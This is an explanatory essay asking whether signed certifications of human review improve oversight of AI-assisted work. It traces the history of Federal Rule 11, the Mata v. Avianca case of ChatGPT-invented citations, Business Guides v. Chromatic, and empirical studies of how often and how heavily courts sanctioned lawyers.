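# Do Signed Attestations of Human Review Improve Oversight of AI Output?

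## What does a person who signs promise, and how did Rule 11 enforce it?

A signed attestation is a person's signed statement that they have done something. Since 2023 a number of courts, and later other institutions, have asked for attestations that a human has checked what AI helped to write. The hope is that people will look at a piece of work before they vouch for it. The same idea is much older in American civil procedure. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil lawsuits in US federal courts, a lawyer's signature on a court paper has carried a promise since 1938. Since 1983 the promise has included that the lawyer looked into the facts and the law before signing.

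Courts usually call an attestation a "certificate." A disclosure is weaker because it states only that the writer used AI, not whether anyone checked the result. In a verification certificate, the signer states that someone has checked the content, usually the cited authorities, which are the earlier decisions and statutes on which a legal argument rests. A court may require a certificate only from people who used AI, or it may require one with every filing, whether or not the filer used AI, in which case the certificate is universal. Individual judges often impose these requirements by standing order, a rule that a judge makes for all cases before that judge.

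### Mata v. Avianca

In February 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca moved the case to federal court and asked the judge, P. Kevin Castel, to dismiss it as filed too late under the Montreal Convention, an air-travel treaty with a two-year limit on claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, was not admitted to practice in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca became the lawyer of record while Schwartz kept doing the work.

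*Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) found that Schwartz turned to ChatGPT because his firm's research service gave limited access to federal cases. He thought ChatGPT was a kind of super search engine. He asked it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit on Mata's claim, then for supporting cases, then for more cases. The chatbot generated excerpts from decisions that did not exist. A reference to a case or quotation that an AI system has made up is now called a hallucinated citation. At some point Schwartz looked for the full text of one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and did not disclose that he couldn't find it.

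LoDuca signed and filed the paper on March 1, 2023. A declaration above his signature stated, under penalty of perjury, that its contents were true and correct. He later testified that he had read it for style, "basically looking for a flow," and for large grammatical errors. He had opened none of the cited cases. He trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than twenty-five years, and Castel found no sign that he had asked Schwartz anything about the research.

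Avianca's lawyers replied two weeks later that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven by name. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Castel searched for the cases too, without success, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions. Schwartz drafted a sworn affidavit for LoDuca to submit in response and attached excerpts. "He looked it over, and he signed it," Schwartz testified. A few minutes with the excerpts would have been enough to raise doubts, because *Varghese* opens as a widow's claim over a man's death and then becomes the complaint of a different man whom an airline had bumped from an overbooked flight. Schwartz admitted on May 25 that the cases had come from ChatGPT.

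A sanction is a penalty that a court imposes, such as a fine, payment of the opponent's legal fees, a reprimand, or striking a paper from the record. On June 22 Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. He also made them send his opinion to Mata and to each judge named as the author of a fake decision. He reasoned that poor research would have been merely unreasonable, and an inadequate inquiry might have been too, but signing without any inquiry was bad faith. He also held the cover-up against them, including LoDuca's false claim to be on vacation, and wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had come clean in March or April. The $5,000 is therefore a poor guide to what a court would fine lawyers only for citing cases they hadn't read.

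### Three uses of a signature

LoDuca signed twice under penalty of perjury without checking either time. His signatures still had effects, but seeing them requires separating three things that people expect of an attestation.

The most obvious way a signature could improve oversight is by prompting the signer to check the work. They may reread a page before signing it because they fear a penalty or are uncomfortable vouching for something they haven't verified. This would counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Schwartz described a severe case of it in himself: "I just never thought it could be made up." LoDuca similarly accepted Schwartz's work without enough checking.

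With a signature, the court also knows whom to blame when a filing turns out to be false, without first working out who wrote which sentence. This can be useful even if it doesn't make filings better. It can also tempt signers to keep records that protect them from blame but don't improve the work.

A signature can also tell readers what someone did to a document, which helps them decide how far to rely on it. If the signer signed without reviewing the document, the signature may do harm, because it makes readers less wary than they would have been of an unsigned one.

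In *Mata*, the signatures did not lead to any checking and they misinformed the court, but they did make clear who was to blame. Cases like this show that a signature can fail, but not how often, because courts don't write opinions about lawyers who check their citations before signing and remove the bad ones.

Here, improved oversight means that people catch more errors before anyone relies on the work, without unacceptable drawbacks. Blaming a signer therefore helps only to the extent that it makes the next signer check more carefully. It also matters who catches the errors. Castel never based a ruling on the fake cases in *Mata*, but Avianca's lawyers had to find them, on their client's time. The drawbacks include the signer's hours, the hours that courts and opponents spend arguing over sanctions, and the chilling effect, in which fear of a penalty or burden discourages legitimate conduct.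 For example, a lawyer might drop a sound but unusual claim because a judge might call it frivolous.

### "Good ground": the rule of 1938

Lawyers' signatures carried a meaning well before Rule 11. Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991), traced the signing requirement back at least to Thomas More's time as Chancellor of England, when counsel had to sign the bills that opened suits in the courts of equity. Counsel whose bill contained scandalous or irrelevant matter could have to pay the other side's costs. The American equity rules of 1842 treated the signature as affirming "good ground for the suit," and the 1912 rules added a certificate that the lawyer had read the document.

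Rule 11 kept nearly all of this when it was adopted in 1938. A lawyer who signed a pleading, the paper in which a party sets out its claims or defenses, certified that he had read it, that "to the best of his knowledge, information, and belief" there was good ground to support it, and that it was not filed for delay. A judge could strike a pleading as "sham and false" if the lawyer had signed it with intent to defeat the rule's purpose. The judge could also discipline the lawyer for a willful violation.

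The word "belief" weakened the promise, because a lawyer who had read the pleading and sincerely believed in it could keep the promise without looking anything up. The penalties were weak as well. In *Sanctions Under the New Federal Rule 11*, Schwarzer (1985), a federal trial judge in California, observed that lawyers and judges rarely invoked the old rule because striking a pleading was an ineffective penalty. The advisory committee of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts the rules had already conceded in its 1983 notes, printed beneath the rule in the U.S. Code (2022), that Rule 11 had not deterred abuses in practice. The committee added that courts were confused about when to act, what conduct to expect of a signer and which sanctions they could use.

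### Inquiry and compulsion: the rule of 1983

In 1983 the committee changed both the promise and the penalty. The signer now had to certify a belief, "formed after reasonable inquiry," that the paper was well grounded in fact and supported by existing law or a good-faith argument for changing it. The signer also certified that the paper had no improper purpose, such as harassment or running up the other side's costs. The certificate covered motions and other papers as well as pleadings. It also bound people who represented themselves, although the committee let judges consider their lack of legal advice.

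Reasonable inquiry means the checking a competent lawyer would have done before filing in the same circumstances. The test is objective, so sincerity does not excuse a failure to check. Schwarzer wrote that there was no room for "a pure heart, empty head defense." He described an injury suit in which the lawyer had never found out the date of the accident, which was readily available and would have shown that the claim had expired. The court ordered the lawyer to pay the defendants' expenses and fees. In a trademark suit over the alleged sale of one pair of ten-dollar jeans, a lawyer and client who had investigated nothing before filing had to pay $20,000 in the other side's fees.

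However, the standard depends on the situation. The committee told judges to avoid hindsight and to consider how much time the signer had, whether the facts could come only from the client, and whether the signer had depended on another lawyer. Someone who signs in a hurry therefore promises less than someone who had plenty of time, but a reader can't tell the difference from the signature.

The committee deleted the old reference to willfulness and wrote that a court "shall impose" an appropriate sanction for a violation, whether an opponent asked for it or the judge acted alone. Judges could still choose the kind and size of the sanction, which could include the opponent's reasonable expenses and attorney's fees.

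Schwarzer thought that a lawyer could not delegate the duty of inquiry but could satisfy it with the product of other people's work. The lawyer may sign on the basis of facts from the client that the lawyer can reasonably believe, but not on the client's mere assurance that facts exist. This distinction applies to LoDuca's conduct in *Mata*, since he had only an assurance, and an implied one. The rule also had the signer certify having read the paper. Schwarzer wrote that this requirement was meant to remove ignorance as an excuse, "not to penalize a lawyer for failing to read it." On his account, the clause was about blame from the start, though it may also have led lawyers to read what they signed.

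### Ten seeds and an hour on the telephone

*Business Guides*, the case in which Kennedy dissented, arose under the 1983 rule and is a clear example of people signing without checking. The company Business Guides published directories for eighteen areas of retail trade. To catch copiers, it planted small errors called seeds in its own listings, such as a transposed digit in a zip code, a misspelled name, or sometimes a fictitious shop. It took the appearance of a seed in a competitor's directory as proof of copying.

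On October 31, 1986, Business Guides sued Chromatic Communications Enterprises, a one-man company working out of a garage in California, and asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that a judge can grant before hearing the case in full. Business Guides' president and a lawyer from its large national law firm signed the application. Business Guides also filed sworn statements under seal alleging that ten seeds had appeared in Chromatic's directory. No one said what was wrong with each listing.

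Three days before the hearing, the judge's law clerk telephoned the law firm to ask what was wrong with each of the ten listings. This was apparently the first time the firm had put the question to its client, which then withdrew its claims about three of them. The judge grew suspicious, and the clerk spent an hour calling the businesses listed. Nine of the ten listings were correct as Chromatic had printed them. Meanwhile the client's director of research, unaware of the clerk's calls, signed a further statement about the remaining seven, after crossing out one more by hand.

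Business Guides and its lawyers at first put the errors down to coincidence. It later emerged that several people had each relied on the one before. A sales representative had drawn up the list of seeds after publication by comparing the printed directory with the questionnaires that shops had sent in. Wherever the two differed, she assumed that the questionnaire was right. In fact the shops had made mistakes on their forms, and the company's proofreaders had corrected them. The tenth listing really was fictitious, but Chromatic maintained that Business Guides had mailed the false entry to it on a questionnaire, and Business Guides did not deny it. The trial judge concluded that the entire lawsuit had no basis in fact, dismissed it for good, and ordered Business Guides to pay $13,865.66, the amount of Chromatic's legal and out-of-pocket expenses.

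The law firm was not sanctioned for the original application because the magistrate accepted that its lawyers had believed the need was urgent and had relied on an experienced corporate client. He faulted them for not investigating further after three seeds had failed as evidence, and the trial judge agreed. By then, however, the firm had dissolved, and bankruptcy law suspended the proceedings against it.

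The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a client who signs a court paper owes the same duty of reasonable inquiry as a lawyer, though what is reasonable may differ between the two. Good faith did not excuse Business Guides, the client in the case. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for the majority that signing "is no longer a meaningless act; it denotes merit." She was thinking of how signatures can inform a judge who hears only one side, as with a sealed emergency application. The judge might give a little more weight to statements whose signers risk a penalty. The case illustrates this poorly, because Business Guides had submitted five signed papers and the judge learned how unreliable they were from an hour of telephone calls.

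Kennedy questioned whether signing would make clients check the paper. He argued that clients seldom have to sign court papers, so most who sign voluntarily will not know that they have taken on a duty, and a duty they don't know about cannot change what they do. He also doubted that a second signature below the lawyer's would sway many judges. The majority was probably right about the wording of the 1983 rule, but Kennedy had the stronger argument about psychology, because a penalty cannot make signers check a paper if they don't know the penalty exists.

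Two slightly earlier U.S. Supreme Court rulings had settled who answers for a bad signature and what sanctions are for. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment* (1989), the Court held that sanctions applied to the individual lawyer who signed, not to the firm. The aim was to hold responsible the person who, by signing, represented that "he personally has applied his own judgment." In *Cooter & Gell v. Hartmarx Corp.* (1990), the Court held that a plaintiff who drops a case can still be sanctioned for having filed it. It said the rule's central purpose was to deter baseless filings, and that compensating the victims of bad lawsuits was incidental.

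### A way out: the rule of 1993

By the early 1990s the committee wanted fewer sanctions motions under the 1983 rule. It kept the duty of inquiry but loosened nearly everything else. It changed "shall impose" to "may impose," so judges no longer had to sanction a violation. It limited any sanction to what would deter the signer and others in a similar position from repeating the violation. Money would ordinarily go to the court as a penalty, and the opponent could recover fees only on a motion and only where deterrence called for it. The committee also reversed *Pavelic*, making a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations except in unusual circumstances, which is why the firm in *Mata* shared the $5,000 penalty. This change has some merit if the aim is to get filings checked, since firms decide which research tools to pay for more often than individual lawyers do. The firm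 in *Mata* expanded its research subscription after the incident.

The largest change was the safe harbor, which requires an opponent who wants sanctions to serve the motion on the other side and wait 21 days before filing it with the court. If the other side withdraws or corrects the challenged paper in that time, the opponent may not file the motion. The committee explained in the U.S. Code notes that under the old rule, parties had kept doubtful claims because they feared that withdrawing them would look like an admission of a violation.

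It also dropped the requirement that signers certify they had read the paper, which was unnecessary because nobody can make a reasonable inquiry into a document without reading it. The same reasoning will matter for certificates about AI, many of which spell out a duty the signer already has.

Under the present text, lawyers and self-represented litigants make their promise whenever they present a paper to the court, whether by signing it, filing it, submitting it or later arguing from it. They certify that, to the best of their knowledge, information and belief, formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances:

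- they have no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay;
- existing law supports their legal contentions, or a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law does;
- their factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation if they mark the claims as such;
- the evidence warrants their denials of the other side's facts, or, if they mark the denials as such, the denials rest reasonably on belief or a lack of information.

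Rule 11's list does not mention citations, but its provision on legal contentions covers them because, as Castel put it, "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" The signer promises a belief formed after proper inquiry and does not guarantee that the filing is correct. A lawyer who inquires properly but turns out to be wrong has not broken the promise.

Either the opponent or the judge can start the sanctions process. The opponent must go through the safe harbor, which lets the lawyer avoid sanctions by withdrawing the paper. The judge issues an order to show cause, which requires the lawyer to explain why the conduct did not violate the rule. Withdrawing the paper at that stage may reduce the penalty but does not bar it. Because withdrawal does not guarantee protection when the judge starts the process, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bound Castel, allows sanctions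 in that case only for subjective bad faith. On an opponent's motion, unreasonable conduct is enough.

Together, the two routes leave a gap. Suppose a lawyer in New York runs a hasty check, misses a hallucinated citation and files. If the opponent notices and serves a motion, the lawyer has three weeks to withdraw the citation and avoid sanctions. If the judge notices, the court can't impose Rule 11 sanctions because the lawyer was careless but honest. The committee insisted that litigants must still "stop-and-think" before they file, but for this lawyer the rule's penalties depend mostly on what happens after someone else has found the mistake. Castel's holding that making no inquiry at all amounts to bad faith closes part of the gap, but it doesn't cover a lawyer who checks carelessly and admits the mistake when caught.

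## How often were lawyers sanctioned under Rule 11, and how heavily?

Rule 11 was at its strictest between 1983 and 1993, when sanctions were mandatory and there was no safe harbor. If the threat of a penalty makes signers check their work, it should have done so in those years. The strength of the threat depended on how often judges sanctioned lawyers and how heavy the sanctions were.

Judges rarely sanctioned lawyers under Rule 11 before it was amended in 1983. *An Empirical Study of Rule 11 Sanctions* (Kassin, 1985) cites a review of the reported cases from 1938 to 1976, which found only nineteen that involved a Rule 11 motion. Judges found a violation in eleven of these and sanctioned the lawyer in three. In the first two years after the amendment, judges published at least 159 opinions about sanctions, and in 65 of those cases they awarded some of the opponent's legal fees. Both counts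 rest on published opinions, and judges publish only some of their rulings, so the size of the apparent increase is uncertain.

### Published opinions and case files

In 1990 the advisory committee began to reconsider the rule and asked the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, to find out how it was working. The Center's *Special issue on Rule 11* (1991) summarizes the results. The researchers chose five district courts whose computerized dockets made it possible to find every case with Rule 11 activity (Arizona, the District of Columbia, northern Georgia, eastern Michigan and western Texas). They searched 55,328 civil cases filed between January 1987 and the summer of 1990, then reviewed the files of the 980 in which a party had asked for sanctions or the judge had raised the possibility.

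The files contained 769 rulings on whether to impose sanctions. Judges in the same five districts published only 66 opinions on Rule 11 between 1983 and 1989, a longer period than the files cover, so at least nine in ten of the rulings did not appear in published opinions.

The published opinions were also unrepresentative. Ten districts produced 58% of them nationwide, and two districts produced 38%. Willging (1988), in *The Rule 11 Sanctioning Process*, a study based on a sample of opinions and interviews with 36 judges and 60 lawyers, concluded that judges had apparently published many of the early opinions to warn other lawyers and to settle what the new rule meant. In these opinions, judges also tended to order the losing side to pay the opponent's fees, which can be high. A lawyer who relied on published opinions therefore saw few of the rulings and probably overestimated the usual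 penalty.

### What the files showed

Many of the 55,328 cases were still open when the researchers searched, so sanctions would have been requested in some of them later. Allowing for this, the Federal Judicial Center estimated that there would be some Rule 11 activity in 2.0% to 3.1% of cases, depending on the district, within about three years of filing. The estimate for eastern Michigan covered only 22 months because the computer records there were newer.

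Opponents initiated nearly all of the 1,264 requests and orders, and judges initiated only 67. Another 342 lapsed because the case ended or the underlying dispute was resolved before the judge ruled on sanctions. When judges ruled, they imposed sanctions 20% to 31% of the time.

| District | Civil cases | Rulings imposing sanctions | Share of all rulings | Median award to opponent | Largest award |
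|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 10,776 | 44 | 26% | $2,750 | $33,904 |
| District of Columbia | 11,695 | 22 | 20% | $3,776 | $50,000 |
| Northern Georgia | 11,809 | 42 | 25% | $1,601 | $50,000 |
| Eastern Michigan | 10,946 | 41 | 31% | $1,000 | $26,335 |
| Western Texas | 10,102 | 56 | 29% | $1,542 | $19,552 |

The Federal Judicial Center's full report to the committee, *Rule 11*, breaks down the 205 rulings that imposed sanctions. Judges ordered payment of fees to the opponent in 169 of them and a fine to the court in 18. Fifty included a non-monetary sanction, usually a reprimand, a warning or a restriction on future filings. One led to a lawyer's suspension from practice. In Arizona, all ten non-monetary sanctions were against prisoners representing themselves, and the court ordered them to supply an additional certificate of compliance with Rule 11 whenever they filed a paper.

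### A few dollars per case

The 205 rulings amount to 0.37% of the 55,328 cases, or about one for every 270. In late-1980s dollars, the threat of a Rule 11 sanction averaged about $4 per case filed if each ruling had cost $1,000, the lowest of the five medians, and about $14 if each had cost $3,776, the highest.

A lawyer weighing the risk might reasonably care about the few very large awards, which barely affect the medians. The means include them, and ranged from $2,091 in eastern Michigan to $6,197 in the District of Columbia. Multiplying each district's mean by the number of orders that stated an amount gives a total of about $542,000, or just under $10 per case. If the awards with no stated amount were average for their districts, the total would rise to about $12 per case.

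The true risk could be higher because the unfinished cases would have produced more sanctions in time. The Center's estimates of eventual Rule 11 activity are about a third higher than the raw count, and raising the number of sanctions by the same proportion gives a rate of about half of one percent. The calculation also leaves out the harm a reprimand or suspension does to a lawyer. On the other hand, some of the 205 rulings punished self-represented litigants, so the rate for lawyers was lower than the rate based on all 205.

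The denominator matters more than any of these. It includes every case, and most cases presumably contained no violation, so the figure of $4 to $14 is a poor estimate of the expected cost to a lawyer who broke the rule. A careless signer should be deterred by the chance of a penalty for those who don't check, but nobody knows how many of them there were. Suppose that one case in twenty contained a paper that broke the rule, and that judges sanctioned only real violations. A violator's chance of a sanction would then be about 7%, and the expected cost between $80 and $280. If violations were rarer, both figures would be higher.

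The five courts may also have been unusual, since the Center picked them for their computers, but counts from elsewhere are similar. The Third Circuit Task Force examined every Rule 11 motion decided in the year to June 1988 by the federal trial courts of Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands. About 0.5% of pending civil cases involved a motion, and judges granted 26 of 140 requests, or 19%, according to Stephen Burbank's 1989 report for the task force, as cited in Hess's *Rule 11 Practice in Federal and State Court* (1992). The 0.5% figure is lower than the Center's partly because the task force compared one year's motions with all the cases then open, whereas the Center estimated what would happen to each case over several years. The success rate was almost the same in the Center's five districts, where 18% of requests, including those that lapsed, ended in a sanction.

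Hess did a similar count of the 6,841 civil cases filed in the federal court for eastern Washington between August 1983 and the end of 1990. Of these, 89 involved a request for sanctions, and judges imposed them 19 times. That is 0.28% of cases, a little below the Center's figure. Nine of the 19 came in 1990, so enforcement there was getting tougher while the committee was preparing to relax the rule.

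The Federal Judicial Center also asked judges across the country how many Rule 11 sanctions they had ordered in the previous year. Of the 551 who answered, 27% had ordered none, and the median was slightly under two. Sixty-nine percent had ordered none on their own initiative. These were estimates from memory, but they are consistent with the files, in which a typical judge used the rule once or twice a year, usually at a lawyer's request.

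### Different judges, different odds

Sanction rates varied widely from judge to judge. In Arizona, one judge imposed sanctions in none of the rulings, another in 11% and a third in 57%. The number of requests also varied, from eight before one Arizona judge to 32 before another. Sanction rates also differed significantly between judges within northern Georgia and within eastern Michigan, but not within the District of Columbia or western Texas.

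These figures could reflect differences in the judges' cases rather than in their standards. Lawyers may have saved their weakest requests for judges who seemed receptive, which would lower those judges' rates. Some judges threw out groundless claims early, before anyone had a reason to ask for sanctions. The Federal Judicial Center listed explanations of this kind and said it could not tell from its data which were right.

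Kassin had already ruled out most of these possibilities with an experiment that gave different judges the same case. He summarized ten recent Rule 11 disputes in two to four pages each, leaving out the original judge's decision. Each of 292 federal trial judges received one summary at random from outside his or her own district, and said whether the filing broke the rule and whether the opponent should receive fees.

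Overall, 48% of the judges would have awarded fees. The share ranged from 11% for a racketeering claim to 86% for a trademark claim, so the facts mattered. But judges often disagreed about the same facts. For example, 32 judges read a summary of a case in which a deputy sheriff sued after losing his job without a hearing. Twelve found a willful violation, nine found a violation that was not willful, and eleven found no violation.

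The answers about honest but careless lawyers bear most directly on attestations. The 1983 rule required sanctions for these lawyers too. Yet of the 175 judges who thought the lawyer had acted in good faith after an inadequate investigation, only 48% would have awarded fees, and few of the rest would have imposed any other sanction. Among judges who saw bad faith, 91% would have awarded fees. Many judges were still applying the old subjective test, so a careless signer who meant no harm had about an even chance of avoiding sanctions, even when the judge had noticed the carelessness.

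Kassin also asked the judges to guess what share of their district colleagues would award fees in the same case. Their guesses ran from 0% to 96%. The average guess was 63% among judges who would award fees themselves and 14% among those who would not. If judges could not predict one another's rulings, lawyers probably could not predict them either.

The experiment has two limitations. It took place less than two years after the rule changed, so some of the confusion may have worn off since. All ten cases also came from published opinions in which sanctions were disputed, so they were probably closer calls than most. Still, the judges' answers seem to reflect how they behaved in court. Those who had granted sanctions at least twice in the previous year awarded fees in 58% of the hypothetical cases, compared with 41% for the others.

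The Federal Judicial Center found some evidence of consistency too. Lawyers asked judges to reconsider 55 sanctions rulings, and the judges reversed themselves three times. District judges reviewed 17 decisions by magistrate judges and overturned one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a judge may accept a ruling as reasonable even if they would not have made it themselves. Kassin's judges, like a judge deciding a new motion, had no earlier ruling to review.

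Sanctions also depended on the type of court. Washington's state courts had almost the same rule as the federal courts, but judges in Spokane County granted only four of 48 requests for sanctions in 1990, when parties filed 4,193 civil cases there. Hess suggests that state judges, who heard motions in rotation, often knew too little about a case to sanction anyone in it. One lawyer described the judges as "really nice people who want to make everyone happy" and pointed out that they were also elected.

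### Could such penalties deter anyone?

Sanctions may have been rare because lawyers checked their papers well, leaving judges little to punish, or because lawyers skipped the check and went unpunished. The sanction counts alone cannot show which. Three-quarters of the judges in the Center's survey said that groundless litigation was a small problem or no problem on their dockets, which favors the first explanation. But a judge can easily miss that nobody checked a paper, especially if the paper happens to be right.

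The penalties could have given lawyers only a small financial reason to check their filings. A lawyer about to sign knows what another hour of checking will cost but can only guess at the penalty it might avoid. If one case in twenty contained a violation, as assumed above, the expected penalty would have equaled the cost of perhaps an hour or two of a lawyer's time. That might be enough time to open the cited cases, but not to interview witnesses or test a client's story.

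Unpredictability probably weakened the incentive further. A penalty encourages lawyers to check only if checking makes them noticeably safer. Kassin found that judges who thought a lawyer had made an adequate inquiry in good faith almost never awarded fees. But judges disagreed about which inquiries were adequate. Opponents challenged complaints more often than any other paper, and lawyers in eastern Washington could not plan around the judge's habits when preparing one, because the court assigned a judge only when the case was filed.

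Uncertainty about the penalty can also frighten people, so someone who dreads a $50,000 award may take more care than the average penalty justifies. Being accused was also a burden, and much more common than being punished. There were about six requests or orders for every sanction, and the target usually filed papers in opposition. But this burden fell on lawyers whether or not they had checked, so it gave them as much reason to avoid provoking their opponents as to check.

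The best defense of Rule 11 is that lawyers feared for their reputations more than for their money. Clients, colleagues and other judges may remember an opinion that calls a lawyer's work frivolous long after the lawyer has paid a $1,000 sanction. The Federal Judicial Center found that in civil rights cases, judges in three of the districts gave sanctions under $1,000 more often when the target had a lawyer. Based on a handful of cases, it hypothesized that judges might think a small sum, combined with the harm to their professional standing, would be enough to deter lawyers. Some judges deliberately targeted lawyers' reputations. In one case that Kassin describes, the court made the offending lawyers circulate its criticism throughout their firm. Castel later did something similar in *Mata*, making the lawyers send his opinion to the judges to whom ChatGPT had attributed fake opinions.

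Yet judges seldom publicly embarrassed lawyers. Only seven of Kassin's 292 judges proposed a warning or reprimand, and he relays one possible explanation, that some judges disliked embarrassing fellow members of the bar. If so, they often spared lawyers publicity because they took seriously how much it could hurt. Most of the rulings in the Center's files also never appeared in the law reports.

The few sanctions that reached published opinions may have had an outsized effect. Lawyers who learned about Rule 11 from those opinions would have overestimated the usual penalty and perhaps their own chance of receiving it. The opinions' bias toward large fee awards makes them useless for measuring enforcement, but it could also have made them an effective deterrent. This is the most plausible way for so small a penalty to have had much effect on lawyers' behavior.

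## Did Rule 11 make lawyers check more before filing?

Light as the penalties were, lawyers may still have checked more because of Rule 11, and several researchers asked them whether they had.

In 1990 Hess put this question in writing to all 1,095 lawyers with an office or home in Spokane County, Washington, and 46% replied. Forty-one of the respondents did at least three-quarters of their civil litigation in federal court. Of these, 71% said Rule 11 had led them to investigate the facts more before filing, and 63% said it had led them to do more legal research. None said they did less. Among the 247 who worked mainly in state court, under nearly the same rule, the figures were 49% and 45%.

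These figures probably overstate the change. Lawyers already had a legal duty to inquire, so "I check more now" was the respectable answer. The question also made it easy to credit Rule 11 for care that might have come from experience or fear of a malpractice suit. An "increase" could mean ten extra minutes in the library or a week of interviews. Lawyers who took the rule seriously may also have been more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it.

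But the lawyers also criticized the rule. Most said it had no effect on papers filed for delay or harassment, and most of those who thought it had changed the cost and length of lawsuits said it had made both worse. Since they were this frank, they probably didn't invent all of the extra checking they reported.

The state-court answers are harder to interpret. Spokane's state judges almost never imposed sanctions, yet nearly half of the lawyers who appeared before them reported investigating the facts more. The duty itself may have influenced them even though it was rarely enforced, or they may have reported what they thought they should be doing. The federal figures were about 20 percentage points higher, as one would expect if enforcement mattered, but the two groups may also have handled different kinds of cases.

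More checking also did not seem to lead to fewer bad papers. Of the same federal lawyers, 62% thought Rule 11 had no effect on the number of frivolous suits, defenses and motions, and 38% thought it had reduced them. Hess quotes Burbank, of the Third Circuit task force, warning that extra inquiry is not a benefit in itself. Since most lawsuits settle, some of the research will never matter. If the majority was right, much of the lawyers' extra effort went into papers that would have been sound anyway. This could happen if careful lawyers took the rule seriously and careless ones ignored it, so that the added work fell mainly on lawyers who had little need of the rule.

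### Threats and warnings

Lawrence Marshall, Herbert Kritzer and Frances Kahn Zemans ran a much larger survey in the spring of 1991. They took lawyers' names from court dockets in eleven federal districts in three regional circuits, leaving out lawyers for the federal government. Each lawyer received a twelve-page questionnaire with a cover letter from the circuit's chief judge. Of 4,496 lawyers, 3,358 (almost 75%) replied. Kritzer and Zemans (1993), in *Local Legal Culture and the Control of Litigation*, analyze the answers of the 2,421 who practiced in one of the eleven districts and in no other federal district.

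| Experience in the previous 12 months | Share of lawyers |
|---|---|
| Worked on a case in which a judge imposed Rule 11 sanctions | 7.7% |
| Worked on a case with a formal request or order that led to no sanction | 23.3% |
| Worked on a case in which someone raised Rule 11 in court or in court papers, but made no formal request | 23.6% |
| Worked on a case in which one lawyer raised a violation with another, only outside court | 34.3% |
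| Did something, or decided against it, because of Rule 11 although no opponent or judge had mentioned it | 29.7% |

The last row comes closest to the effect a signature should have, since these lawyers acted before anyone complained. But it doesn't show how many checked more, because a lawyer could also answer yes after, for example, dropping a claim or suing in state court instead. Lawyers who had long ago made checking a habit, meanwhile, might not have remembered a particular occasion. Fewer than a third recalled acting on the rule in the past year, while 71% of Hess's federal lawyers reported a general increase in factual inquiry. The periods and questions differ, but the gap is another reason to be wary of the higher figure.

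Lawyers were over four times as likely to have encountered Rule 11 in a letter or conversation outside court as in a case that ended in sanctions. These exchanges may have influenced them more than judges' orders did. In northern Illinois, 44% of lawyers had been in a case with an out-of-court accusation, and 40% had acted in anticipation of one. In Montana, the figures were 20% and 23%. Across the eleven districts, the share of lawyers who had acted in anticipation had a correlation of about 0.8 with the share who had been in a case with an accusation, and about 0.6 with the share who had been in a case with sanctions. Eleven districts are too few to show whether accusations or sanctions mattered more, and lawyers who had Rule 11 on their minds may have remembered more of both, as well as more of their own precautions.

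Judges also threatened lawyers with sanctions. In the Federal Judicial Center's November 1990 survey, two-thirds of judges said they had warned a lawyer that a particular filing might lead to sanctions, though most of these had done so in only a few cases. Spokane's federal judges told Hess that 59 of their 64 warnings had worked. The judges were assessing their own warnings, but the claim is plausible, because a lawyer told by the judge that a paper looks bad has an obvious reason to fix it.

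Unlike a signature, such a warning comes after the judge or the opponent has looked at the filing, or at least heard the argument, and found a problem. The lawyer then corrects it. That can spare everyone a sanctions dispute, but it saves the reader little checking. Warnings improve checking before filing only if lawyers remember them the next time they sign.

### What judges noticed

The Center sent its 1990 questionnaire to all 751 federal trial judges, and 564 completed it. They answered only for cases in which both sides had lawyers. About 41% thought the problem of groundless litigation in their district had eased since 1983, 43% thought it was unchanged, and 8% thought it was worse. The rest said there had never been a problem.

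Judges thought the rule worked best on complaints, the papers that open lawsuits. Fifty-three percent rated it moderately or very effective at deterring groundless factual claims in complaints, and 46% said the same of groundless legal claims. Only 29% said so of groundless denials in a defendant's answer. One judge who seldom saw the rule used against defendants still credited it with "a substantial effect on pre-filing investigations by plaintiffs." The difference makes sense if lawyers responded to the risk of being challenged, since opponents asked for sanctions over complaints far more often than over answers.

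The Center also asked judges to rate Rule 11 against other ways of managing groundless litigation.

| Method | Moderately effective | Very effective |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rulings on motions to dismiss | 27% | 51% |
| Prompt rulings on motions for summary judgment (judgment without a trial) | 28% | 51% |
| Early conferences to narrow the issues | 36% | 40% |
| Informal admonitions | 40% | 31% |
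| Sanctions under the rules on exchanging evidence | 50% | 22% |
| Rule 11 sanctions | 37% | 23% |

Only two forms of fee-shifting, which make one side pay the other's legal fees, scored lower than Rule 11. The methods at the top of the table do not depend on the signer. For example, a judge who rules promptly on a motion to dismiss has to examine the claim. Judges thus had more confidence in their own early scrutiny than in the threat of sanctions attached to a lawyer's signature. The Center suggested another explanation, that Rule 11 seemed less effective because judges used it less often, and both explanations could be true.

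Even so, 81% of judges said that the rule's overall effect on litigation was positive, and 80% wanted to keep it as it was. Most judges (72%) also thought that its benefits outweighed the time it took them, but that comparison leaves out the hours that lawyers spend accusing each other.

### Arguments about sanctions

Lawyers called these disputes satellite litigation, because they revolved around a case without deciding it. Hoffman (2011), in *The Case Against the Lawsuit Abuse Reduction Act of 2011*, writes that the 1983 rule generated nearly 7,000 reported decisions in under ten years. Hoffman was arguing against a bill to restore mandatory sanctions, and the number probably overstates how many disputes there were. The Center searched for published opinions from 1984 to 1989 and found 2,690 that seemed relevant, but more than half only mentioned Rule 11 in passing or as an analogy, which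 left 1,181 from trial and appeal courts combined. Hoffman's count covers more years and probably includes many passing mentions.

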